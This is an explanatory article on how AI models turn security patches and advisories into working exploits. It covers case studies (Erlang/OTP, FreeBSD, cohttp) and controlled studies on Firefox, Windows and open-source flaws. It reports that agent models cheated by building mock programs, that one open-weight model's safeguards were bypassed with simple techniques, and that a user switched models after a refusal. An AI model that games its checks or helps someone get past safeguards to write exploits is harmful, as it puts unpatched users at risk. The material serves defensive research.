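# AI-written exploits built from patches and advisories before public proof-of-concept code

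## What patches and advisories reveal, and why exploit code is withheld

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something they shouldn't be able to, such as run commands on another person's server. The software's maker fixes the flaw with a change to the program, called a patch, and publishes an advisory that says which versions are affected and how serious the flaw is. Public vulnerabilities get a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Attackers read patches and advisories too, and many systems keep running the old version for weeks or years. Researchers who have written working attack code have therefore often withheld it while users update. Since 2025, AI models have written such code from the patch or advisory alone, as in Matthew Keeley's attack on a flaw in Erlang/OTP, a platform for building networked software. Whether withholding code still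 delays attackers depends partly on how much it delayed them before AI models could write it.

### From private report to public exploit

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found BlueKeep, a flaw in the remote-desktop service of older versions of Windows, and, as is usual, reported it privately to Microsoft. After such a report, the finder and the software maker normally agree to an embargo, keeping the flaw secret until a set date, usually the release of the patch. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) explains the reasoning with a hypothetical case in which a company needs six months to deploy a patch and attackers need three to build an exploit. Publishing without warning would leave users under attack for three months, whereas reporting privately and waiting would let the company deploy the patch first.

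Microsoft released the BlueKeep patch on 14 May 2019, even for Windows XP, which it no longer supported. BlueKeep was now an N-day, a vulnerability that is public or patched but still open on systems nobody has updated. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap. BlueKeep's patch gap was long, and in September the scanning firm BinaryEdge still counted just over a million exposed machines.

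By then, other people had attack code of two kinds, and security writers often call both "PoCs". A proof of concept (PoC) shows that someone can trigger the flaw, and may only crash the program. An exploit uses the flaw to gain something, such as control of the machine. According to Trend Micro's *Metasploit Publishes Working BlueKeep Exploit* (2019), the successful BlueKeep code that existed before September was usually private or defanged.

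That changed on 6 September, 115 days after the patch, when the security company Rapid7 announced an *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019). Metasploit is a free toolkit for testing systems' defences by attacking them. The exploit was unfinished: the user had to enter details of the target by hand, and a wrong entry crashed the target. On 23 October, decoy machines that the researcher Kevin Beaumont kept online began to crash. Sophos reported that another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found Rapid7's exploit in the attack code, which installed a program for mining cryptocurrency. Microsoft (2019) confirmed that the exploit came from Rapid7. According to Security Affairs, Microsoft's researchers had also seen crashes of the remote-desktop service rise from 10 to 100 a day from the date Rapid7's exploit was published. The October attackers had had access to the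 patch since May, but they used Rapid7's exploit.

### Reading a patch

Patch diffing means comparing a program before and after a patch to identify the vulnerability it fixed. This can be easy with open-source software, because the developers put the fix in a public repository where anyone can read the changed lines. They may also add a regression test, which checks that the flaw does not return and may show how to trigger it. The fix can also be visible before users can install it. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports a median of 19 days between the public fix and the release that contained it for 18 security fixes in the Firefox browser.

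Open-source projects plan around this. In March 2018 the developers of Drupal (2018), a system for running websites, gave a week's notice of a "highly critical" fix. They announced the 90-minute window in which they would release it but withheld the details. They asked site owners to set aside time for the update because exploits might follow "within hours or days".

Makers of closed software such as Windows ship only compiled files, the machine instructions that a processor runs. Compilation strips out most of what makes code readable: variable names, types and much of the structure. An analyst has to reconstruct readable code from the versions before and after the patch, match up their functions, and decide which differences matter for security. Tools have long helped with the comparison, but the analyst must still work out what input reaches the changed instructions and what harm it does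 there, then get past the operating system's defences against turning a crash into control. Few people could do all this. Xiao and colleagues describe exploit development as historically the step in an N-day attack where expertise was scarcest. Attackers without that expertise had to wait for someone else's exploit code, and withholding the code was meant to prolong that wait.

### Automatic exploits in 2008

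Researchers automated part of this work long before language models could do it. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) built a system that compared five Microsoft programs with their patched versions, all in compiled form, and produced an attack on each unpatched version. Many flaws exist because a program accepts input it should reject, and programmers often fix them by adding a check. The system relied on these checks, because each one shows where a flaw is, and any input that fails it will probably harm the old version.

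Their worked example is a program that adds 2 or 3 to a number from the user and reserves that much memory. A sum too large for 32 bits wraps round to nearly zero, so the program reserves far too little. Only three of about 4.3 billion possible inputs cause this, so someone trying inputs at random would hardly ever find one. The patched version adds a line checking that the sum is larger than the input, and a reader can calculate all three inputs from that line.

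In the paper's notation, P is the old program, P′ the patched one, and φ a rule that classes a run as safe or unsafe. The task is to find an input x such that

φ(P(x)) = unsafe, but φ(P′(x)) = safe.

The system compared the two files with an existing tool and listed the new checks. For each check, it derived a formula describing the inputs that reach the check and fail it. A solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of conditions, then looked for such an input, and the authors tried what it found on the old program.

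The hard part was the number of routes through a program. A formula that covers every route to a check may be too big to solve, while a formula for a single recorded run may cover a route on which the check can never fail. The researchers tried both, along with a combined method that follows a recorded run part of the way and considers every route from there. For two of the five flaws, one in a network protocol and one in PNG image handling, only the combined method worked.

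For each program, the fastest successful method took between 28 seconds and a little over six minutes, including the time spent comparing the files. The authors knew of no public exploit for three of the five flaws. Three of the attacks at first only crashed the program, and the authors had to launch them repeatedly before one took control. Of the other two, one read protected files on a web server and one froze the machine.

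The method worked only on flaws that a programmer had fixed by adding a check. If the patch enlarged a block of memory instead, the system had no check to analyze. It could also miss a flaw when an attack had to fail two new checks together. Five programs are too few to show how often the method would work on other Microsoft patches, and Brumley and colleagues did not claim that it always would. They argued that defenders should estimate attackers' abilities conservatively, and so should assume that anyone who has received a patch also has an exploit.

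They criticized the way companies released patches. It took about 24 hours for 80 percent of machines to check Windows Update for a new patch, long enough for the earliest recipients to attack the rest. They proposed that companies disguise the changes in a patch, speed up delivery by letting users' machines pass patches to one another, or send patches out encrypted and later broadcast a short key to everyone at once. None of these helps a machine that is offline. With encryption, users also have a fix that they cannot yet apply, perhaps while some attackers are already using the flaw.

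### How long attackers took before AI

The best-known interval between a patch and an attack is that of WannaCry, ransomware that infected more than 300,000 computers in May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft's patch. Xiao and colleagues cite it to show how much time defenders used to have. It is a poor measure of how long patch diffing takes, because the attackers didn't need to diff the patch. They used exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency, as Microsoft explained that month in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*. According to the security writer Bruce Schneier in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, Microsoft issued the patch in March, a group known as the Shadow Brokers then exposed the flaw online, and WannaCry came a month after that. The attack does show how many machines can remain unpatched after two months.

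In *Think Fast*, Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020) of the security firm Mandiant studied a broader sample of 60 vulnerabilities from 2018 and 2019. Attackers exploited 58 percent of them as zero-days, before a patch was available. They exploited another 12 percent within a week of the patch and 15 percent more within a month, which is about 16 of the remaining 25 or so. Xiao and colleagues reverse this result when they cite the analysis as finding that 16 of 25 took a month or more. Even before AI, attackers exploited most of the N-days in this sample within a month of the patch, two of them within hours. The true intervals may have been shorter, since Metrick and colleagues could date exploitation only by the first reported attack.

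Mandiant's average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 44 in 2020 and early 2021, according to SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*. It then fell to 32 days in 2021–22 and five in 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Some of that fall comes from the mix of cases, because the average includes attacks made before a patch, and 97 of the 138 flaws in the 2023 sample were zero-days. But attacks on N-days were also coming sooner.

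### Whether publishing code helped attackers

The argument for withholding exploit code is that few attackers have the expertise to write their own. A public exploit helps the rest, and each week without one gives more systems time to update. Withholding cannot protect everyone, because updating is slow. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction*, a study of vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020, found that organisations took 97 days to close half of their open cases even when the patch came out before any exploit code.

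People who publish exploit code answer that defenders need it too. Rapid7 argued that defenders who rely on free tools need access to attackers' capabilities to understand the risk, and it urged users to test their intrusion-prevention systems against the BlueKeep exploit. Working code also proves that a flaw is real to a maker or administrator who doubts it, and it helps people write detection rules, which search a system's logs for signs of an attack. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) reports that for 33 of the 45 flaws it evaluates, Python code was public a median of 22 days before the first published rule. Defenders could have used that time to write a rule, but attackers also had the code.

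Not everyone has withheld exploit code. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found public exploits for only 3,164 of 75,807 vulnerabilities. For those, the median time to publication was two days, but the mean was 91 because a minority came out very late. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted from the patch instead. It found that of 11,079 exploits in a large public archive, 14 percent came out before the patch and 23 percent in the week after it.

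Kenna Security tried to measure the effect of publishing exploit code by commissioning the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to combine records of updates at nearly 500 organisations with detections of attacks. Among vulnerabilities that attackers used, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. When code was published before the patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier than when it was published afterwards.

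The study also tested two of the publishers' arguments, that early exploit code spurs people to update and that it speeds up the signatures security products use to recognise an attack. Fixes took 63 days on average when the code preceded the patch, against 53 otherwise. Signatures also came more slowly when code was published early.

These are correlations, and researchers do not choose at random which flaws to write code for. A flaw that is easy to exploit and present on many machines attracts both researchers and criminals, and would be attacked more often even if no one published exploit code. The 98-day figure comes from comparing code released before a patch with code released after one, so it supports waiting for the patch but does not show how much waiting another month would help. Kenna Security nevertheless recommended a longer wait and praised Google's Project Zero, a team that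 hunts for flaws, for adding 30 days.

Mandiant's findings on that later period are mixed. Metrick and colleagues listed nine flaws that were attacked within two days of public code, including the Drupal flaw of March 2018, which attackers used a day after code appeared. But they chose those nine for their speed, and thought that public code does not always make attacks more likely or faster. They expected it to speed up attacks mainly on flaws that need no action by the victim. Help Net Security reported that in Mandiant's 2023 data, 72 percent of the flaws with public code had no known attacks, and the release of an exploit had no consistent relation to when attacks began. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) also treats public code and attacks as only loosely linked, since many attacks use code that is never published.

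How hard a flaw is to exploit explains some of the variation. Mandiant's analysts compared a flaw in a WordPress payment plugin with one in Fortinet's remote-access software. Attackers began using the plugin flaw soon after an exploit appeared, because it was simple enough for automated campaigns. The Fortinet flaw also drew immediate attention and public exploits, but attacks took much longer to begin. Exploiting it required corrupting memory on systems with several layers of protection, and attackers still had to do that work even with the published code.

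## Exploits that researchers wrote with AI

CVE-2025-32433, the flaw that Matthew Keeley attacked in April 2025, was easy to exploit. It was in Erlang/OTP's server for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to a machine remotely. The server acted on certain messages that it should have refused until the user had logged in, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run commands on it without a password. Attackers did not have to corrupt memory, the step that made the Fortinet flaw slow to exploit.

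Four researchers at Ruhr University Bochum found the flaw without a language model. Bäumer (2025) explained in a reply on the oss-security mailing list that they used state machine learning, which works out a server's internal rules by sending it messages and observing how it behaves. The results showed that the server changed its behaviour during the opening exchange, at a point where it should have closed the connection. An existing tool for testing SSH servers had missed the flaw because the server never replied to messages sent too early.

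### From disclosure to attacks

- 16 April 2025: The Bochum team disclosed the flaw on oss-security, a public list for open-source security, with a severity score of 10 out of 10. Fixed versions of Erlang/OTP were already available.
- 17 April: The security company Horizon3 announced that it had written a quick exploit and that this had been "surprisingly easy". Tenable's *CVE-2025-32433* quotes the announcement, in which Horizon3 urged users to act because public code would probably follow soon. Horizon3 did not release its own.
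- 17 April: Keeley, of the firm Platform Security, published an exploit and then a post on how he had made it with AI.
- 18 April: Tenable reported that someone had released another exploit. It knew of no attacks yet.
- 22 April: Konstantin Lazarev of GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, published an exploit that he labelled "AI-free".
- 1 May: Unit 42 detected its first attempt to use the flaw against a customer.
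- 9 June: The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, according to SecurityScorecard's advisory *Erlang Erlang/OTP SSH Server Missing Authentication for Critical Function Vulnerability (CVE-2025-32433)* (2025).

Keeley wrote that he had a working exploit before any were public. He was certainly among the first. In *Re: CVE-2025-32433*, Solar Designer (2025), who runs the oss-security list, forwarded the code to the list 33 hours after the disclosure and described it as just published. Solar Designer had until then seen only a fake exploit and a recording of an unreleased one that was probably real. But according to a second Tenable notice, several exploits were public as of 17 April, so another may have come out within hours of Keeley's, before or after.

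Unit 42 detected the first attempt two weeks after the first exploits became public. Its firewalls then flagged 3,376 attempts, nearly three-quarters of them at educational institutions, with a surge in the first nine days of May. Some of these attempts would have given the sender a remote command line on the target. Others only made the target look up an address belonging to watchTowr, a security company, which Unit 42 interpreted as a sign of security testing. 1 May is therefore only an approximate date for the first real attack, and Unit 42 could also have missed earlier attacks on networks it does not protect. It did not say whose code the attackers used, but several public exploits were available by May.

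### What Keeley and the models did

Horizon3's report that the exploit was easy to write made Keeley wonder whether an AI model could do it. In his post, he credited OpenAI's GPT-4, which he used through ChatGPT, with most of the steps: understanding the description of the flaw, identifying the change that fixed it, comparing the code before and after, locating the flaw and writing an exploit.

Keeley gave a more modest account to Thomas Claburn of The Register. GPT-4 first responded to his request with a fuzzer, a program that sends large numbers of malformed inputs to a server to try to break it. Keeley thought that it would not have come close to a working exploit without the patch. He had it write a script to compare the vulnerable and fixed code, gave it the differences, and asked what had caused the vulnerability. GPT-4 correctly answered that the old code lacked a check, added in the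 new code, that refused messages from users who had not logged in. Patch diffing is easier on open-source code like this, and a comment in the patch also explained the rule that the old server had broken.

The exploit that GPT-4 wrote from this did not work. Keeley opened it in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to fix it. He was surprised when the repaired version ran. The published program is under 4,000 bytes, and Keeley released it with files for setting up a vulnerable test server. GPT-4 had also helped with the server, and Keeley thought such help would close knowledge gaps that used to hold attackers back.

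Keeley, who tests systems' security for a living, played a small but important part. He picked a flaw that a competent team had just called easy, saw that the model needed the patch, recognised that the first exploit had failed, and knew to try a second model. He also had a vulnerable server on which to check whether the result worked. By his estimate, the job would have taken specialised knowledge of Erlang and hours of manual debugging a few years earlier, and with AI it took an afternoon.

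### Whether AI made the difference

Solar Designer called the result very impressive, but he pointed out that the fix came with a regression test that "already was almost a public PoC". The test connected to a server, sent the forbidden messages, and checked that the server now disconnected. It contained the main steps of the attack in the right order, with a harmless command where an attacker would put a harmful one. To turn the test into an exploit, an attacker had to change the command and rewrite the steps as a program that could run outside Erlang's test system.

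That still takes some work, and GPT-4 failed on its first attempt. But it is mostly translation between programming languages, which language models already did well in 2025, and it is much less work than figuring out from a changed line what input would reach the flaw. Keeley's exploit is therefore little evidence of how the same models would have done with the fix alone, and researchers have since tested models without the regression tests.

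People without AI could use the same hints. Lazarev (2025), in *CVE-2025-32433*, described writing his exploit without knowing Erlang. He understood the flaw from the comment in the patch, looked up what the forbidden messages do, and took "obvious hints" from the regression test about which ones to send. He then wrote a short program around an existing SSH library. His account undercuts Keeley's estimate that the job used to require specialised knowledge of Erlang, at least for this flaw.

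Lazarev's exploit is an imperfect comparison. It appeared five days after Keeley's, when a working exploit and an account of how it was made were already public, and Lazarev knew of the AI-assisted one. He did not say how long he took. Horizon3's exploit is better evidence, because the company had it before Keeley started, but Horizon3 did not say in its announcement whether it had used AI.

A fast exploit was probably possible here without AI. Skilled people could have written one within a day or so of the disclosure, and Horizon3 did. AI may have reduced the time and knowledge Keeley needed, but the only evidence is his own estimate, which no one has checked against a person of similar skill working without a model. The best-supported part of his account is that two commercial models of early 2025, with the patch and a professional checking their work, could produce a working exploit in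 an afternoon.

The case also shows that one company can achieve little by withholding its code when a flaw is this easy to exploit. Horizon3 kept its exploit private, but Keeley's was public within about a day. Horizon3's remark that the work had been easy may even have led to a public exploit sooner, because it prompted Keeley to try.

### FreeBSD: memory corruption in an afternoon

A harder test came in March 2026 with CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers. A network message could overflow a block of memory in the kernel, the core of the system. FreeBSD published its advisory on 26 March and credited the discovery to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who had used the company's model Claude. Three days later, the security company Calif asked Claude to write an exploit.

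According to Calif's *MAD Bugs*, work on the exploits began at 9.45 a.m. and ended at 5 p.m. Claude worked for about four of those hours, and the person supervising it was away from the keyboard for much of the day. Calif finished with two exploits that used different strategies, and each gave an attacker elsewhere on the network a command line with full control of the machine.

Claude started from the advisory, without a regression test or an existing exploit for this flaw, and was told to install the latest vulnerable version of FreeBSD and trigger the flaw there. It set up the test machine, including the network services that the attack needed, and attached a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. It first miscalculated where the overflowing data would land in memory, then corrected the error by sending marked data and reading the crash records. The attack code did not fit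 in one message, so Claude sent it in pieces and kept the server running in between. It also traced a repeated crash in the last stage to a setting left over from the debugger. Much of this work takes scarce expertise in turning a memory error into control of a machine.

Calif's staff wrote none of the code, but they did guide Claude. They published all 44 messages they typed, several of which mattered. They reminded Claude that the kernel's memory addresses were predictable, and pointed it to an exploit for a different FreeBSD flaw, stored in a nearby folder, so that it could see how that exploit had opened a command line. They also rejected plans that would not have worked for an attacker outside the machine, and at one point told Claude to go step by step. A beginner could have given only some of this guidance. Many of the other messages were questions about what Claude was doing or requests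 to improve its write-up.

FreeBSD was also an easier target than most current systems. Modern Linux kernels load at a random place in memory so that attackers can't predict addresses, but the affected versions of FreeBSD did not. They also lacked the usual guard value beside the block of memory that overflowed, which would have revealed the overflow before it did harm. Calif pointed out both gaps itself. One reader replied that AI had matched the exploit writing of the 1990s. That fairly describes the defences Claude faced, but not how fast it worked, and machines running FreeBSD were exposed even though the technique was old.

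Calif mentioned no public exploit for the flaw at the time, but it said that someone had privately shared another exploit for it, also written by Claude. Calif did not say when it received that exploit. A reader found that the versions of Claude he tried, Opus and Sonnet 4.6, refused to write an exploit for the flaw. Calif's post does not name the version it used.

### cohttp: an exploit from a hint

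In the third case, the person had even less information to give the model. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the compiler for the programming language OCaml, was helping to fix a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. The flaw was a path traversal, meaning a specially written web address could make the server send files from outside the folder it was supposed to share. Someone using Anthropic's model Claude Fable had found the flaw and reported it privately.

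Madhavapeddy (2026) recounts in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that, before studying the proposed fix in detail, he asked his AI agent to look for problems in how the affected code handled file paths. Claude Fable refused on security grounds, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. It found several related problems, and his agent wrote an exploit that worked against a server on his own machine in under a minute.

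He concluded that a rumour of a flaw is now enough. His own hint was better than most rumours, because he knew that the flaw was real, which code it was in and roughly what kind it was. A path traversal is also among the simplest flaws to exploit, since the attack can be a single web request. Once the model had found the mistake, it had little left to write, so the "under a minute" doesn't show how long flaws like FreeBSD's would take to exploit. Still, an outsider could get a hint as good as his from a careless question on a mailing list, and in this case the model needed neither a patch nor an advisory.

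The developers put the fix in cohttp's public repository on 14 August, six days before the release that contained it, according to OCaml Security Advisories' *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026). Madhavapeddy posted it there so that more people would review it, and about ten minutes later his website began to receive requests of the kind that would exploit the flaw. He took this as a sign that automated systems were watching public repositories. Willison (2026), a programmer whose blog brought Madhavapeddy's account to a wider audience, cited it as evidence of attempted exploits within minutes of a patch.

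The requests prove that someone was looking for path traversals on his server that day, but not that the fix prompted the search. The same trick works on other software with the same mistake, and an advisory from JuliaLang (2026) describes a similar flaw in a different web library. Scanners that try known tricks on every server they can find would send such requests anyway. They are also fast. When Pillar Security set up a decoy server for *Caught in the wild real attack traffic targeting exposed clawdbot gateways*, the first probes arrived within minutes.

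Madhavapeddy did not report how often his site had received such requests in the days before the fix. The ten-minute gap between the fix and the requests would be hard to attribute to chance if there had been none for weeks, but it would mean nothing if they came every hour. Logs from other sites running cohttp would also help, because an attacker who had learned of the flaw from the repository would have little reason to try only one site. The requests also do not show whether AI helped write them. His own experiment makes it plausible that an attacker could have turned the fix into an exploit in ten minutes, but it does not show that one did.

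### Successes without a denominator

The three cases show that AI models can write working exploits from a patch, an advisory or a well-informed hint, in anywhere from under a minute to a working day. They can't show how often this works. Keeley published because his exploit ran. If Claude Sonnet had failed to repair it, he would probably have written nothing, and no one knows how many other people have tried, failed and not published. The refusals that Calif's reader met are known only because he left a comment. The successes also involved flaws that were simple or poorly defended, and people who knew enough to correct a model or replace it. To find out how often models succeed, researchers have to choose the flaws before they know the results, and count the failures.

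## Controlled tests of AI on patches and advisories

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of ten language models on 15 known flaws in open-source software. Each model had five attempts at each flaw, working as an agent that could use a browser, a command line and web search. It also had a description of the flaw, usually from the CVE entry. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87 percent) at least once, although only 40 percent of its attempts succeeded. The other nine models, eight of them open-weight, exploited none.

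Without the descriptions, GPT-4 correctly identified five flaws but exploited only one, so finding the flaw was not its only difficulty. The descriptions probably also helped with the attack, since some CVE entries include details of how to exploit the flaw. Rohlf (2024) disputed the paper's conclusions in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* and noted that most of the 15 flaws were common kinds of web flaw. The agent could search the web, so the 87 percent may include flaws for which it found someone else's instructions.

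Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, ran a much larger test. Their system, CVE-Genie, attempted 841 flaws in open-source software, all published after the training data of its two OpenAI models ended. For each flaw, it collected the source code, the CVE description, and the patch and advisory where they existed. It then set up a vulnerable copy of the software and wrote an attack and a script to check that it worked. Other agents reviewed each step because the models sometimes cheated, for instance by building a mock version of a program they couldn't install. CVE-Genie reproduced 428 flaws, or 51 percent, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. Some of the attacks only make a program fail with an error, so they are PoCs in the narrower sense.

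About half of the advisories already contained a PoC, which the system could copy and check. Ullah and colleagues write that 231 of the 428 reproduced flaws had no PoC in their advisories, but their breakdown makes that count doubtful. Among the 25 most common types of flaw, which cover 590 of the 841, CVE-Genie succeeded on 56 percent of those with a PoC and 43 percent of those without. For the count of 231 to be right, its success rate on the remaining flaws would have to be more than four times as high without a PoC as with one. The breakdown shows at least 117 successes without a PoC.

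The researchers also tested CVE-Genie with less information on 15 flaws it could reproduce reliably. It reproduced 11 without the advisory, 10 without the patch, and 9 with only the CVE description. In one case without an advisory, it derived the attack from the patch's regression test. Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet reported that year that their own system produced exploits for even less, about $1 each, in 10 to 15 minutes.

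### Tests with only the patch

The security company Bishop Fox tried patch diffing with language models in 2025, and researchers ran larger tests in 2026. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max on 100 Linux kernel flaws that people had already exploited for a Google reward programme. The researchers gave the model the patch for each flaw and tools for reading the source code and for running and debugging the vulnerable kernel, but no internet access. In a single run, the model crashed the kernel through 56 of the 100 flaws, and repeated runs raised the total to 64. Attempts, including failed ones, took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average. The researchers read the logs of the main run to confirm that the crashes came from the intended flaws, but they did not ask the model to turn any crash into control of the machine.

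*PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 190 flaws in JavaScript packages. The models received the vulnerable code, the fix and the developer's short note on the fix, but no report of the flaw. With direct prompting, the older GPT-4o-mini produced a working PoC for 19.5 percent of the flaws, and the more recent Qwen3.7-Plus for 77.9 percent. A method that rewrites the prompt after each series of failures raised Qwen's score to 85.3 percent, so the choice of model mattered much more than the method. At least one of the flaws dates from 2018, and the models' training data may have included information about some of them.

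Tran and colleagues also measured how often an attacker would have only the patch. Of 26,803 CVEs with a patch on GitHub, developers had fixed 97 percent before the CVE became public, by a median of 18 days. Seventy percent of the patches included no test files. An attacker watching these repositories would therefore usually see the fix before the advisory, and without a regression test.

### Anthropic's study of Firefox and Windows

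Xiao and colleagues asked Anthropic's models for full exploits as well as crashes. They started with 18 fixes to SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, which attackers commonly use to get into the browser. The model received the changed lines, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no advisory or internet access. The researchers also removed the regression tests, so Solar Designer's objection to Keeley's result does not apply.

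A crash counted only if the model's code crashed the old copy of the engine but not the fixed one, which ruled out unrelated bugs. An exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript cannot normally reach, again only on the old copy.

The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, each of which lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The models had no source code and worked from the compiled files before and after the patch, Microsoft's advisory, and the output of standard patch-diffing tools. To check a result, the researchers ran the model's code from an ordinary account on a fresh copy of the vulnerable system and looked for a crash or full control. This check was weaker than the one for Firefox because they used another language model to check whether the attack used the right flaw, and they do not report running the attacks on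 patched Windows.

The strongest model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders. Claude Opus 4.8 was the strongest generally available model. Each model had three attempts per flaw at each stage.

| Model | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

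The models differed more in turning crashes into control than in causing them. Two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, each crashed Windows through 13 flaws, but neither produced an exploit. Opus 4.8 gained the ability to read and write the kernel's memory in several attempts but never combined the steps. On Firefox, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one exploit each. Mythos Preview was also more consistent than Opus 4.8. Given 50 attempts to crash Firefox through each flaw, it succeeded every time on seven flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.8.

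Mythos Preview first crashed Firefox after about 12 minutes, produced its first exploit in just under an hour, and had all eight after roughly 12 hours. These are best-case times, because for each flaw the researchers added the fastest successful attempt at a crash to the fastest at an exploit. They are still far shorter than the median wait of 19 days for a Firefox release containing the fix. An attacker ten times slower would have had about two weeks before users of the standard release could install the fix.

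On Windows, Mythos Preview took up to six hours to produce the 18 crashes, which cost about $2,200 in total. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of enrolled devices and does not force them to restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those devices received the patch.

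Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those 14, and it gained full control through one of the flaws rated unlikely. Administrators who postpone patches because of these ratings may be taking more risk than they think.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that a lone operator with no specialised expertise could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, but their study did not test such a person. Experts built the set-up, told the model which changes fixed security flaws, and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models. In the Firefox test, they also started the exploit stage from a working crash. The eight Firefox exploits took 12 hours, which is longer than an afternoon.

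The targets were also easier to exploit than a real victim's machine. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone. The full browser runs web page code in a sandbox, and an attacker usually needs another flaw to escape it. The Windows exploits are useful only to someone who already has access to the machine.

### Epoch AI's study of an open-weight model

Most attackers could not have used Mythos Preview, but GLM 5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, is an open-weight model. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Its safeguards give little protection. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, bypassed them 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques.

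The research group Epoch AI tested what an unsophisticated attacker could do with this model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes attacks on the full Firefox browser. The goal was a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. Such a page could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website.

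For each Firefox version, GLM 5.3 received the browser, some simple tools and all the information that was public on the day of release. The researchers told it to look for fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, then gave it no more help. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to identify the security fixes itself. It also chose which flaws to attack and how to combine them.

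GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took about 12 hours, against a limit of 48. Each version was current for about a week on average, so an attack that took the full 48 hours would have left even people who updated promptly exposed for several days. None of the companies through which the researchers ran the model, including Z.ai itself, blocked the work. The researchers had presented it as a security exercise, but an attacker could do the same.

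Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker would not need to keep the model offline, but would probably have to pay for some trial and error. The $1,000 is better read as the cost of one more attack by someone who already has a working set-up.

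The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second flaw that no one had published. The fixes led GLM 5.3 to flaws that gave it limited control inside the browser, and the unpublished flaw then let it reach the visitor's files. Cornelißen reports that the model found this second flaw again by itself in every attempt. These attacks were therefore only partly N-day attacks, and their successes were not independent, since the same unpublished flaw helped with several. Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. The researchers expected this to make similar attacks "at least substantially more difficult", but did not establish whether GLM 5.3 could still succeed.

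### Comparing the two studies

Epoch AI and Anthropic counted different things, so Epoch AI's six out of six can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's eight out of 18. Anthropic measured how many individual patches a model could turn into exploits. Epoch AI let the model choose among all the fixes waiting for release, and the model needed only one workable combination per version, so GLM 5.3 could have failed on most of the patches and still had a perfect score. Epoch AI's measure is the relevant one for an attacker who wants to break into Firefox and doesn't care how. Anthropic's is more useful for judging the threat from someone who needs to exploit a particular flaw, perhaps because the target runs only one vulnerable program.

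Epoch AI's test was also harder in two respects, because the model had to find the security fixes and defeat the whole browser. Anthropic's test better isolated the effect of the patch, because the model worked from one known fix at a time and an exploit counted only if it failed on the fixed copy of the engine. Unlike Anthropic, Epoch AI was not testing its own model.

### Flaws and programs that resisted

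Even Mythos Preview failed to produce exploits for 10 of the 18 Firefox flaws and 13 of the 21 Windows flaws. Xiao and colleagues do not say what the failed cases had in common. Ullah and colleagues give more detail about CVE-Genie, which reproduced only six of 34 flaws in desktop applications and one of 13 in blockchain and financial software. It also reproduced only three of 10 flaws in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Some attempts failed because CVE-Genie could not click through a graphical interface. Others failed because it reached the limit of $5 and 45 minutes per flaw, often while still trying to install the software.

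A failure in these tests is weak evidence that a flaw is safe from AI. Pu and colleagues got eight more crashes just by running the same model again. Newer models also succeed where older ones failed. Opus 4.5 crashed Firefox through only two of the 18 flaws that Mythos Preview later attempted.

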